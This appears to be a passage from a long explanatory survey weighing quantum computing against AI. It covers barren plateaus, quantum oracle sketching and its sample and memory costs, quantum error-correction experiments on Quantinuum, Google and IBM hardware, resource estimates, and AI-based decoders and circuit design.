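If the angles start at random values, each squared sine or cosine is 1/2 on average, so the variance of the slope, which here is the average of its square, is 2⁻ⁿ for n qubits. For 50 qubits this is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An average over R runs is uncertain by about 1/√R, so distinguishing such a slope from zero takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, runs. At a million runs per second, that is about 36 years for one angle in one update.

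McClean, Boixo and colleagues called this problem a barren plateau in 2018 and showed that it affects a wide class of circuits with random starting angles. McClean and two of his coauthors, Babbush and Neven, later worked on quantum oracle sketching. Other researchers found that hardware noise can also flatten the slopes, and that training often gets stuck at poor solutions even when the slopes are measurable.

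Some circuits avoid barren plateaus. In the example above, adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives slopes of ordinary size. But each term then depends on a single qubit, and a classical computer can calculate it easily. Cerezo and colleagues have argued that a classical computer can also do the calculation for most of the circuits that researchers have proved free of barren plateaus. The training signal comes from a small part of the space of amplitudes, and a classical computer can keep track of that part, sometimes after a first round of measurements on a quantum device.

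This hasn't been proved for every circuit. In 2024 Gil-Fuster and colleagues showed how to build trainable circuits that classical computers can't efficiently imitate, though they didn't claim the circuits are useful. Well-chosen starting angles might also help, since the usual barren plateau results assume random ones.

Comparisons with ordinary machine learning have been discouraging so far. In 2024, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 datasets from six kinds of two-category classification task. Classical models with standard settings did better overall. When the researchers removed the entanglement from a quantum model, it often did just as well or better, which suggests that quantum effects contributed little to what the models learned. The simulated circuits were small, so the study provides little evidence about how large error-corrected machines would perform.

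Quantum computers have a proven advantage in learning from some classical data, but usually for artificial tasks. In 2021, for example, Liu, Arunachalam and Temme proved an exponential advantage for a classification problem whose labels come from discrete logarithms, a number theory problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently with Shor's algorithm. Researchers don't expect ordinary data, such as photographs, to have labels like these. The proof also relies on the standard assumption that classical computers can't compute discrete logarithms efficiently.

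*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has drawn attention because its result needs only 30 to 40 noisy qubits. The examples are themselves quantum states, each with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs on its amplitudes. The learner has to name two positions that form a pair, as determined by a hidden string of bits, and say whether their signs agree. A quantum learner can work out the string from the training examples and then measure each new state in a way that compares the paired amplitudes. At one microsecond per measurement, a learner that has to choose its measurements beforehand would need months or even years to collect enough data to do as well.

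Danaci and colleagues call the task contrived. Their results come from simulations, and they extrapolated the measurement circuits from at most 22 qubits. Even if an experiment confirms the advantage, it would be an advantage in learning from quantum data, as in the Sycamore experiments, rather than from text or images.

### Quantum oracle sketching, step by step

Many quantum algorithms need an oracle that looks up data in superposition, but ordinary data come one sample at a time. In April 2026, Zhao and six co-authors showed how to build such an oracle from the samples.

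Suppose a table has N positions, each with the value 0 or 1. The oracle should reverse the sign of the amplitude at every position whose value is 1. A quantum computer can do this gradually, because an amplitude is really a complex number. It behaves like an arrow on a flat surface, and turning the arrow by 180 degrees reverses its sign. The computer starts with a superposition of the positions and then works as follows:

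1. It receives a random sample, which consists of one position and its value.
2. If the value is 1, it turns the amplitude at that position by 180 × N/M degrees, where M is the total number of samples it will use. If the value is 0, it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample and takes the next one.
4. After M samples, each position has come up about M/N times, so the turns add up to about 180 degrees wherever the value is 1.

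With 8 positions and 8,000 samples, the computer makes each turn 0.18 degrees and never stores the table. Each position comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 30, so the total turn is typically within about 5 degrees of 180.

Random disturbances normally destroy a superposition, and for random operations in general, keeping the error small would take on the order of N² samples, which would eliminate the advantage. Here, a number of samples proportional to N is enough, because turns at different positions don't affect each other and their order doesn't matter. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) gives the sufficient number as 2π²N/ε, where ε is the permitted error. For a billion positions and an error of 1 per cent, that is about 2 trillion samples.

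An algorithm that queries the oracle Q times needs a newly built oracle for each query. The errors add up, so each oracle has to be Q times more accurate, which takes Q times as many samples. The total number of samples therefore grows as Q², so a thousand queries need a million times as many samples as one query. Zhao's team proved that this rate is the best possible.

Because of the Q² rule, a quadratic saving in queries gives no advantage here. Grover's algorithm needs about √N queries, so building its oracles from samples would take on the order of N × N samples, while going through the table once takes only N. More generally, if a classical algorithm needs C queries for a task, then by the team's theorem a classical machine given the same number of samples needs memory of at least about C/Q². For Grover's search this is about 1, which is no advantage. The method needs problems with a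 much larger gap between C and Q, and the team used one where a few quantum queries replace almost N classical ones.

### How a few qubits can replace a large memory

*Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) compares quantum and classical memory using Hidden Matching, a puzzle that shows how quantum memory can do better on ordinary data. The computer receives a million bits one at a time. Someone then divides the million positions into pairs, and the computer has to pick any one pair and say whether its two bits were equal.

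A classical computer can't store only the bits it will need, because the pairs arrive later. If it keeps k of the N bits at random, the expected number of complete pairs among them is k²/(2N), so it must keep about √(2N) bits, or 1,400, to expect one complete pair. No classical method does fundamentally better. A quantum computer can record each bit as the sign of one amplitude, using 20 qubits for all one million positions. When the pairs arrive, it measures the qubits in a way that picks out one pair at random and shows whether its signs agree.

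Measurement destroys the state, so the 20 qubits can be used to answer only one question. Voronova proved that answering m questions after all the data have arrived takes a number of qubits proportional to m, for m up to about √N. When m reaches about √N, quantum memory is no better than classical memory. If data keep arriving between questions, the computer can rebuild the state and continue to use a small memory.

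The order of the data matters too. In another version of the puzzle, the pairs are mixed in with the bits at random. A classical computer then needs very little memory, because it can store the first pair it sees and wait for those two bits. Several known quantum advantages for streams of data depend on the questions coming last. This is less of a problem for quantum oracle sketching, because its proofs allow for randomly drawn samples. Voronova notes that researchers have already run streaming algorithms on a trapped-ion quantum processor, though the machine learning applications of oracle sketching need much more.

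Gülbahar applies the idea to sensors dropped from an aircraft over a disaster area. A receiver collects their readings, the sensors erase them, and aerial images afterwards show which sensors landed near each other. The receiver must then estimate how often neighbouring sensors disagree. A quantum receiver's memory grows with log N, while a classical receiver needs at least on the order of √N bits in the worst case. If the images come first, a classical receiver can choose a few neighbouring pairs and store only their readings, and the exponential advantage disappears.

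Even when the images come last, a classical computer needs little memory, so an exponential gap in theory can still be a small saving in practice. Gülbahar describes a classical method that needs about √N × log N bits for N sensors. For a trillion sensors, that is about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, before constant factors.

### The theorems on classification and dimension reduction

Zhao's team proved much broader results for two standard tasks, linear classification and dimension reduction. In linear classification, each example has many features, such as how often each word occurs in a film review, and one of two labels. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the label from whether the total is positive or negative. In dimension reduction, the computer finds the direction along which the examples vary most and places each example along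 it.

For both tasks, the team proved that a quantum computer can make accurate predictions with a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Any classical machine that matches its accuracy on all datasets covered by the proof needs exponentially more memory. The data must meet certain conditions. For instance, each example must have few non-zero features, and the label of a new example must not be too close to borderline.

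The proof doesn't assume that quantum computers are faster than classical ones. The memory advantage would hold even if BPP and BQP, the classes of problems that classical and quantum computers solve efficiently, were the same, and even if the classical machine had unlimited time.

The advantage is limited, though. A classical machine with enough memory to store the whole dataset can also simulate the small quantum computer, because it can handle the number of amplitudes involved. So the advantage is at most the difference between needing a few dozen or a few hundred qubits and needing a classical memory about as large as the data.

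The team also addressed how to read out the result. The quantum computer repeatedly prepares its answer state, measures it in randomly chosen ways, and keeps a short classical record. An ordinary computer can then use the record to predict labels for any number of new examples with few non-zero features, so the quantum state doesn't have to be rebuilt for each one. The method is consistent with Holevo's bound because the record is short and can only be used for predictions of this kind.

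If the source of the data stays the same, the proven advantage of a quantum computer is that it needs less memory. A classical machine with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may finish sooner, because its operations are faster. If the source changes over time, a classical machine with too little memory also needs superpolynomially more samples and time, meaning that both grow faster than any fixed power of the dataset's size. This is because it can't gather enough information about one situation before the next replaces it.

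The proof that classical machines fail uses datasets that the team built to be hard. The quantum algorithm isn't limited to those datasets, which is an improvement on the discrete logarithm example. But a collection of film reviews may be much easier for a classical machine than the datasets in the proof, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the quantum advantage would be on the reviews.

### The tests on film reviews and RNA

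Zhao's team tested this by classifying Internet Movie Database reviews as positive or negative and by telling cell types apart using RNA measurements from about 68,000 blood cells. These measurements show how active each gene is in each cell. The team later added newsgroup posts and chemical compounds from drug research.

By the paper's count, the quantum computer would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. To see why so few are enough, suppose a dataset has 50,000 texts and 100,000 different words. The computer needs two 18-qubit registers to number the rows and columns of an enlarged table, because 2¹⁸ is just above 250,000 (the texts plus twice the words). Another 16 qubits number the non-zero entries in a row or column, and three are for bookkeeping, which brings the total to 55.

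To reach the same accuracy, classical methods that store all the non-zero data needed a million times as much memory. Streaming methods, which also discard each sample but keep a weight for every feature, needed ten thousand times as much. A streaming method can save memory by merging features at random, so that several words share one weight, but this makes it less accurate.

The team ran its tests without a quantum computer. It had proved that the quantum algorithm converges to the same answer as the ordinary method, so it found that answer with a classical computer and counted the qubits the quantum algorithm would need. Circuits of that length on about 60 logical qubits are beyond classical simulation, so the team didn't simulate the complete algorithm. It did simulate the sketching step alone, for tables of up to 1,000 positions, and the number of samples required agreed well with the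 theory.

The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number. Multiplying 60 of these units by ten thousand gives 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Multiplying by a million gives 240 megabytes, which any phone can store, while each logical qubit requires many physical qubits.

The classical competitors were also general-purpose methods. Two of them, which keep exact weights for the features that seem most important, were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than the simpler ones at medium memory sizes but hardly more accurate at the largest. They still had to store thousands of numbers or more to match the quantum result. The team left methods designed for a particular dataset to future work, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain against the best method for each dataset.

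### Memory against time

The tests didn't measure how long the quantum computer would take. A classical program that keeps one four-byte weight for each of a billion features needs 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. A quantum computer that makes a billion updates would take about 12 days if each update took 1 millisecond, which is an assumption because no machine can run this yet.

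The table extends this to other sizes, using the team's formula for the number of qubits. It assumes as many examples as features and at most 1,000 non-zero entries in any row or column.

| Features | Classical memory for the weights | Logical qubits | Time for one update per feature, at 1 ms each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4 megabytes | 57 | 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 4 gigabytes | 77 | 12 days |
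| 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 97 | 32 years |
| 1 quadrillion | 4 petabytes | 117 | 32,000 years |

The quantum computer takes far too long on problems large enough to make classical memory expensive, and it saves little of value on the smaller problems it would finish soon. Faster updates would help. At 1 microsecond per update, the trillion-feature case would take 12 days. Updates at different positions can also run in parallel in principle, since their order doesn't matter, but this would probably take more qubits.

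One update per feature is also far too few. By the bound above, a single oracle query on a billion positions with an error of 1 per cent needs about 2 trillion samples, which would take more than 60 years at 1 millisecond each. Reading the answer takes even more samples. If a prediction depends on the sign of a number about 1/10,000 in size, the computer needs about 100 million runs by the 1/√R rule, each with fresh samples. The classical streaming methods in the tests came close to their final accuracy after a few dozen passes through the data.

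Zhao's team acknowledges that a simple estimate from its theorems gives impractically large sample counts for real datasets. The team thinks such estimates are too pessimistic, because a prediction can be right even when the calculation behind it is imprecise. That is plausible, but testing it would require simulating or running the whole circuit.

In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, the Substack writer amithagar accuses the team of hiding the running time in a clause about extrapolating to larger machines "while ignoring the exponential runtime overhead". The paper's latest version still has such a clause, but it now describes the ignored running time as roughly proportional to N, the size of the data, and the same for both kinds of machine.

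Both descriptions can be true of the same running time. N doubles with every qubit added to a register, so a time proportional to N is exponential in the number of qubits. But it isn't exponentially longer than the time a classical computer with enough memory would take, because that computer has to read the data too. Elsewhere in the essay, amithagar says the two times are of the same order. The criticism is still right that the extrapolation leaves out a running time that would be enormous at large sizes.

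amithagar otherwise thinks highly of the mathematics. The essay counts only three broad classes of problem with a proven, substantial quantum advantage (factoring, simulating quantum systems and unstructured search) and says that machine learning on classical data would be the fourth if the result holds up.

The most widely repeated claim about this work comes from the same extrapolation. In his post on Quantum Frontiers, Zhao wrote that a processor with 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. He added that this would also require datasets and processing time on the scale of the universe. If the dataset had 10⁸⁰ items, roughly one for each atom, reading it at a billion items per second would take more than 10⁶³ years.

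The number 300 is also hard to derive from the team's own tests. A register of 300 qubits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the classifier needs two large registers. By the formula used for the table, 300 logical qubits would therefore handle fewer than 10⁴³ features, and 10⁸⁰ features would take about 550 logical qubits. The main text of the latest version says more cautiously that hundreds of logical qubits could outperform extremely large classical systems.

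The strongest case for the method is data too large to store. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A small quantum computer could in principle absorb information from every event, but it would have to process the data as fast as the collider produces it. One petabyte per hour is about 280 gigabytes per second, so if each update took 1 millisecond, it would have to take in 280 megabytes.

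### Running it on a real device

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what it would take to run the method. The quantum state has to survive until the last sample arrives, and each new sample has to control a computation that is already running. Most quantum computing services instead accept a finished program, run it and return the results.

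Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples beforehand and turns them into a fixed circuit. If the same position comes up several times, the computer combines that position's turns into one. This version loses the proven memory advantage, because storing the circuit takes memory.

The test task was to find related DNA sequences among 32 artificial ones, made up of eight mutated versions of each of four parent sequences. Each sequence was 512 letters long, and the program described it by how often each possible four-letter string occurred in it. The collection contained 16,288 such strings in total. With 8,192 samples and one oracle call, a noise-free calculation found a sequence from the right family 99 per cent of the time, although its similarity scores were slightly off. This supports the team's view that good predictions may need fewer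 samples than the worst-case bounds suggest.

The problem was that the circuits were long, even for a smaller version of the task that needed nine qubits and 1,024 samples. The classical computer combined repeated turns, leaving 393, but these still took about 398,000 two-qubit gates in a circuit about 418,000 steps long. Spreading the same number of samples over eight oracle calls increased the length to about 962,000 steps.

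The reason is that a turn has to affect one position out of 512 and leave the rest alone, which can involve every qubit in the register. In this test, each turn took about 1,000 two-qubit gates. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per gate, a single turn would go wrong more often than not. Markidis assumed that the qubits were connected in a line and used only light compiler optimisation, so shorter circuits should be possible, but they would have to be hundreds of times shorter to run without error correction.

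### Linear models and large language models

Quantum oracle sketching lets a small quantum computer take in ordinary data without QRAM and produce useful predictions with linear models, which removes what looked like a basic obstacle. But most linear models already fit in cheap memory and train quickly, so someone sorting film reviews, for example, would gain nothing by waiting for an error-corrected quantum computer. The method could be worthwhile for a fast data stream that is too large to store, especially if its source keeps changing, but only if quantum updates become fast enough to keep up.

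No known theorem shows that a few hundred qubits could replace the weights of a large language model. The theorems cover models whose answer comes from a single set of linear equations, or from the main direction of variation in the data. A language model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, and training changes all the layers together. Language models might seem to need the memory saving more, because a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and developers have to spread it over several chips.

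Memory is also only one of the resources that training requires. The training run in the earlier example would still need 6 × 10²⁴ operations even if memory were unlimited. Developers use linear classifiers alongside language models, for instance to filter training text, but these already run easily on ordinary chips. Unless someone extends the theorems to networks that learn their own features, quantum oracle sketching gives little reason to expect better language models.

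## What quantum hardware can do now, and what AI would need

Most of the algorithms in the last two sections need dozens or thousands of logical qubits and long runs without an error. By late 2026, the best hardware could store a logical qubit very reliably, but it could run only short programs on error-corrected qubits. AI is helping to improve the hardware and the programs, so each technology could speed up the other.

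### Five errors per million rounds

Quantinuum's Helios computer uses 98 charged barium atoms as qubits and moves them so that any two can interact. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested how well Helios stores a logical qubit. They used colour codes, which are error-correcting codes that come in several sizes. Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct any one, two and three physical errors, respectively. In each run, the team prepared a logical qubit in a known state, checked it for errors 20 times and read it out. A run failed if the result was still wrong after correction.

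| Distance | Physical qubits, including those for the checks | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The last column is the share of failed runs divided by 20.5, because the team counted the preparation as half a round. The record of five errors per million is based on only three failures, and its 68 per cent confidence interval runs from three to nine errors per million.

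The trend matters more than the record because each step up in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold, so a larger machine could reach much lower rates without an enormous number of extra qubits. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports the company's estimate that a competing superconducting machine would need around 900,000 physical qubits.

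If the twelvefold trend continued, a distance of 19 or 21 would be enough, and the code would spread each logical qubit over 271 or 331 physical ones. These counts agree with the projection only if it excludes the qubits used for checks, which roughly doubled the total in the experiment. The trend would also have to hold for six or seven more steps, and the team has measured only two so far.

At distance 7, one logical qubit and its checks occupy 73 of Helios's 98 qubits, so the machine can hold only one. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, which Quantinuum's researchers published in September 2026, describes a code that needs, not counting checks, 10 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 37 for the distance-7 colour code. The new code's error rate was about 46 per million rounds. Discarding the least certain 0.4 per cent of runs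 reduced this to about 9 per million, though that figure has a very wide margin of error.

### Superconducting and neutral-atom machines

Live Science reports that Google's superconducting Willow chip had 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, about 150 times the rate on Helios. But Willow works much faster. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) allows about 1 microsecond to interpret each round of checks on superconducting qubits and about 1 millisecond on trapped ions or neutral atoms. At those speeds, a billion rounds would take about 17 minutes on superconducting qubits and about 12 days on trapped ions or neutral atoms.

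Quality also varies across a single chip. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) tested a distance-3 code in 88 places on IBM's Nighthawk processor. After five rounds, the stored value was wrong 3.4 to 17.2 per cent of the time for one type of state and 6.0 to 39.8 per cent for another, depending on the location. The distance-3 rate on Helios works out at about 0.3 per cent over five rounds.

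Neutral-atom computers hold uncharged atoms in place with lasers. In 2025, Bluvstein and colleagues, a Harvard-led group, ran error correction on up to 448 atoms and found that a larger code had about half as many errors as a smaller one. Neutral atoms are therefore also below the threshold, though by a much smaller margin than Helios. Their advantage is that lasers can trap very large numbers of atoms.

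### Why storing information is easier than computing with it

A stored qubit goes through the same checks repeatedly. The decoder, the classical program that interprets the checks, can run at the end and correct the final result. The Helios team decoded its data this way after the experiment.

Gates make errors more likely, and a gate between two logical qubits can spread an error from one to the other. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of simple two-qubit gates at distance 5 and found about seven errors per 100,000 gates. They could not test distance 7 because two logical qubits of that size would not fit on Helios.

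The Vanguard USA, citing New Scientist, describes this rate as roughly ten times the storage rate, but the comparison mixes two code sizes. At distance 5, the storage rate was 3.8 errors per 100,000 rounds, so the gap is closer to a factor of two. However, the gate sequences had only one round of checks for every seven gates. In 100,000 attempts, seven gates would produce about 49 errors, while storing two logical qubits for one round would produce about 8. Computing was therefore about six times as error-prone as storing per round of checks.

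The experiment also used only Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard gate. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made entirely of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind. The usual choice is the T gate, which leaves the amplitude of 0 unchanged and rotates the amplitude of 1 by 45 degrees.

In a colour code, the machine can perform a logical Clifford gate by acting on each physical qubit separately, or on matching pairs from two logical qubits, so an error can't spread within a logical qubit. A theorem shows that at least one gate that a general-purpose quantum computer needs can't be performed this way. For a T gate, the machine usually prepares an extra logical qubit in a special "magic state", checks it, entangles it with the data and measures it. The result determines whether the data need a further correction, so the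 decoder has to finish before the computation can continue.

*Logical gate set tomography* (2026) illustrates the overhead of error correction. On Quantinuum's older H1-1 machine, one round took 50 physical two-qubit gates and 12 measurements. Circuits with T gates also needed extra attempts because the researchers had to discard some runs.

Decoding during a computation has improved quickly. On 2 December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced that Helios had run what it believes is the first universal (using a complete set of gates), fault-tolerant computation controlled by graphics processors in real time. The computation required seven decisions based on measurements made during the run, and one of its codes stored eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. The Czech news site Lupa.cz describes an experiment by Rutgers University, IBM and others that controlled up to 100 physical qubits by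 measuring and resetting them during the run. The experiment included almost 5,000 two-qubit operations and a similar number of measurements and resets.

Some of the algorithms proposed for AI have now run on logical qubits. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran the optimisation algorithm QAOA and the equation solver HHL this way. The largest QAOA run used 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation. Twelve qubits can represent only 4,096 candidate solutions, which a laptop could check almost instantly.

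### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a much larger computation, done with the University of Chicago, that used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. IBM called it one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction and said it was beyond the practical reach of classical computers, but both claims need qualifying.

The experiment used a code to detect errors but did not correct them. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) explain that they discarded every run in which a check failed. The remaining runs behaved as if the gates had about a tenth of their usual error rate.

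The task, producing bit strings from a random circuit, has no practical use. The experiment's main contribution is a way to estimate the accuracy of a circuit that nobody can simulate. The team started with a Clifford circuit, whose accuracy is easy to measure. They then added T gates only where the gates would not affect the checks, so the checks caught the same errors as before. This gave a lower bound on the accuracy of the harder circuit.

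On IBM's chip, these T gates are adjustments to the control signals and add practically no noise. On a fully error-corrected machine, each T gate would normally require a magic state, so running 468 of them would be a much greater achievement.

The claim about classical computers stood for about two weeks, until Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37.3 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 processors. The qubits in IBM's circuit were in an open line, so a classical computer could work from one end of the line to the other instead of forwards in time, as a standard simulation does. The largest table it had to store had 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁷⁰ for a list of all the amplitudes. Their calculation also supported IBM's estimate of the circuit's accuracy.

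Martiel and colleagues then closed the line into a ring, so that this shortcut no longer works, and added the three researchers who had simulated the earlier version as co-authors. The current version of the paper reports 64 qubits, 2,336 two-qubit gates and 314 T gates, with 12 further qubits for the checks. It reports a fidelity, or closeness of the final state to the ideal one, of at least 0.349, where 1 would be perfect. Manabe and colleagues estimate that their exact methods could not simulate this version in practice, though someone may find a better method. Similarly, soon after a 2023 neutral-atom experiment with 48 logical qubits, Maslov and colleagues published a fast classical simulation of its circuits.

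Discarding runs also limits how long a circuit the method can handle. The team kept about 1 run in 2,600, which left 1,389 results from about 3.6 million runs in 14.5 minutes. If a circuit twice as long had to pass twice as many equally demanding checks, about 1 run in 7 million would survive, or one every 27 minutes at the same speed. On the same assumption, a circuit four times as long would produce one result about every 350 years. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

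### What particular tasks would need

Researchers have made fairly complete estimates of the resources needed to simulate physics and chemistry. In 2022, Beverland and colleagues at Microsoft made one for simulating how 100 interacting quantum magnets change over time. For FeMoco, the cluster of atoms in the enzyme that makes ammonia, the table uses a 2021 estimate by Lee and colleagues, based on a machine with about four million physical qubits. The nine-hour estimate mentioned earlier is more recent.

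The entries for AI come from the methods in the last two sections.

| Task | Logical qubits | Operations | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating 100 interacting quantum magnets | 230 | 2.4 million T gates | About 1.5 seconds at 10 microseconds per step |
| Calculating the lowest energy of FeMoco | About 2,100 | About 5 billion Toffoli gates | Under four days |
| Classifying film reviews with oracle sketching | Fewer than 60 | No complete estimate | No estimate |
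| Oracle sketching with a billion features | 77 | About 2 trillion samples for one query | More than 60 years at 1 millisecond per sample |
| Training a sparse neural network with a million updates (Liu and colleagues) | No estimate | About 1 trillion steps, before logarithmic factors | About four months at 10 microseconds per step |
| Training a very wide neural network using QRAM | No estimate that includes the QRAM | No complete estimate | No estimate |
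| Training a leading language model | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The last row is empty because nobody has a quantum algorithm for the task. The other gaps exist because nobody has worked out a full circuit for a realistic dataset, including loading the data and reading the result.

Simulating quantum magnets is the closest to being possible. It takes 2.4 million T gates, which require an error rate somewhat below the five per million that Helios reached for storage. But it also requires 230 logical qubits, and T gates as reliable as that storage.

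### A million quantum operations against a training run

Quantum researchers call the next stage the "megaquop" regime, in which a machine can perform about a million operations without an error. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. That is about 500 billion billion times as many, but the two kinds of operation are different, so the ratio can overstate or understate the gap.

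If a quantum computer does ordinary arithmetic, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 340 logic operations, based on figures from Hoefler and colleagues. A million operations would therefore allow about 3,000 multiplications. Processing a single token in a language model with 100 billion weights takes 100 billion multiplications. For this kind of work, a megaquop machine would be far worse than the ratio suggests.

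Now suppose it simulates a quantum system with 100 logical qubits. A classical computer that stored every amplitude would have to update about 10³⁰ numbers for each of the million gates, or 10³⁶ updates. That is about two billion times the compute of the Grok 4 run. Cleverer classical methods can avoid most of this work for some circuits, as Manabe and colleagues did for IBM's, but no such method is known for others.

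The value of a quantum operation therefore depends on whether an algorithm can use the amplitudes. Some algorithms can use them to simulate molecules, but no known algorithm can use them to train a leading model, so a developer planning a training run should treat a megaquop machine as one that does a few thousand multiplications.

### Roadmaps and the pace of AI

Quantinuum plans to release Apollo, a universal fault-tolerant computer, by 2029. IBM's roadmap schedules Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates, for 2029, and Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates, for 2033. If IBM's machines work as planned, Starling could handle problems about as large as the quantum magnets, and Blue Jay would come close to the size needed to simulate FeMoco.

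The US Department of Energy has set a nearer target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard" operations by the end of 2028, in a competition with up to $215 million in funding, according to OKDiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The Spanish news site says IBM has reached 438 hard operations on up to 70 logical qubits, so the target requires about 230 times as many operations. It also says IBM and its partner, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, don't define a hard operation precisely. If the 438 operations come from experiments like the one in July, IBM would have to start correcting errors to reach the target, because almost every run of a longer version would fail a check.

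Steven Flammia, an outside researcher at Virginia Tech, called the Helios result "definitely an impressive technical advance", The Vanguard USA reports, but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations. Scaling up is also difficult because errors accumulate across qubits. At five errors per million rounds for each logical qubit, a group of 100 would have an error about every 2,000 rounds.

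AI is changing faster than quantum hardware. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If that rate continued for three more years, roughly until Apollo is due, training compute would grow 64- to 125-fold. High costs or electricity shortages could slow this growth, and more compute doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in ability. But AI developers can already buy the hardware they need for their next model, while quantum engineers still have to show that most of their hardware can work at the required size.

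Much more capable AI will therefore probably arrive before quantum computers contribute much to it. Even if developers meet every roadmap, the machines of 2029 will be suitable for simulation but far too small and slow for training AI. The order could change if AI progress stalled for a decade or more, or if someone found a quantum algorithm that could learn from ordinary data in a reasonable time with a few hundred logical qubits.

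### Neural networks that find errors

AI contributes most directly to quantum hardware through decoders. A decoder must infer whether the logical qubit has changed only from which checks failed. This is difficult because many combinations of physical errors cause the same checks to fail. A better decoder lowers the logical error rate without changing the qubits.

Google researchers introduced AlphaQubit in 2024 and trained it first on simulated errors, then on data recorded on Google's Sycamore chip. It made about 6 per cent fewer errors than a very accurate but slow method and about 30 per cent fewer than a faster one. That version was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

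The newer Cascade decoder, from Gu and colleagues at Harvard, is for codes that pack many logical qubits together. One of these, the Gross code, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical qubits, plus additional qubits for the checks. The standard decoder for such codes passes messages between neighbouring checks by fixed rules, and can get stuck when several possible errors explain the check results equally well. Cascade, a neural network, also combines information from neighbouring checks, but it learns its rules from examples. It can apply the same rules everywhere because the code has a regular layout.

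In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, Cascade made about 17 times fewer logical errors than Relay, a recent fast decoder, and about 4,000 times fewer than the older standard method. The logical error rate was around one in ten billion per round. On the more common surface code, Cascade reached a logical error rate of one in a billion at distance 15, while a standard decoder needed distance 19, so Cascade would need about 40 per cent fewer physical qubits.

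Weaker decoders had hidden a property of the codes that explains part of the gain. Researchers usually predict a code's error rate from the smallest combination of physical errors that can make it fail. Gu and colleagues found that these smallest combinations are rare. At realistic noise levels, most failures come from larger ones, whose probability falls much faster as the hardware improves. Estimates from the usual formula may therefore overstate how many qubits a machine needs.

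Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per round on one Nvidia H200 processor. That is fast enough for ions and neutral atoms but about 40 times too slow for superconducting qubits. (Lupa.cz reports about 4 microseconds for Crevasse, a decoder from the company Iceberg Quantum that has also run only in simulation.)

*CoDecoder* (2026), by another group, supports the published accuracy. The group rebuilt Cascade for a smaller code and got error rates within about 5 per cent of the published ones at three of four noise levels. At the highest noise level, the published rate was 19 per cent lower than the group's. They also put a smaller, faster network in front of Cascade to handle the easy cases. In one test, this made decoding about ten times faster, with 2 per cent more failures.

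The evidence from real hardware is less one-sided. Lavasani and colleagues tested two neural decoders on the Helios data after training them only on simulated data. At distance 5, the neural decoders failed 37 and 29 times, while two conventional decoders failed 17 and 18 times. At distance 7, the failure counts were too small to tell the decoders apart. Frontier, one of the conventional decoders, was also fast enough to keep up with the machine. Training on real data might improve the neural decoders, but the Helios record did not depend on AI.

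### Circuits designed by language models

AI can also reduce the number of qubits and gates that an algorithm needs. Lupa.cz describes an October 2026 system from Harvard, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra, in which language models write complete quantum circuits. A classical simulator evaluates each circuit, and the models then try to improve it. On eight tasks, a combined measure of qubits and running time fell by factors of about four to more than 9,100 compared with known designs.

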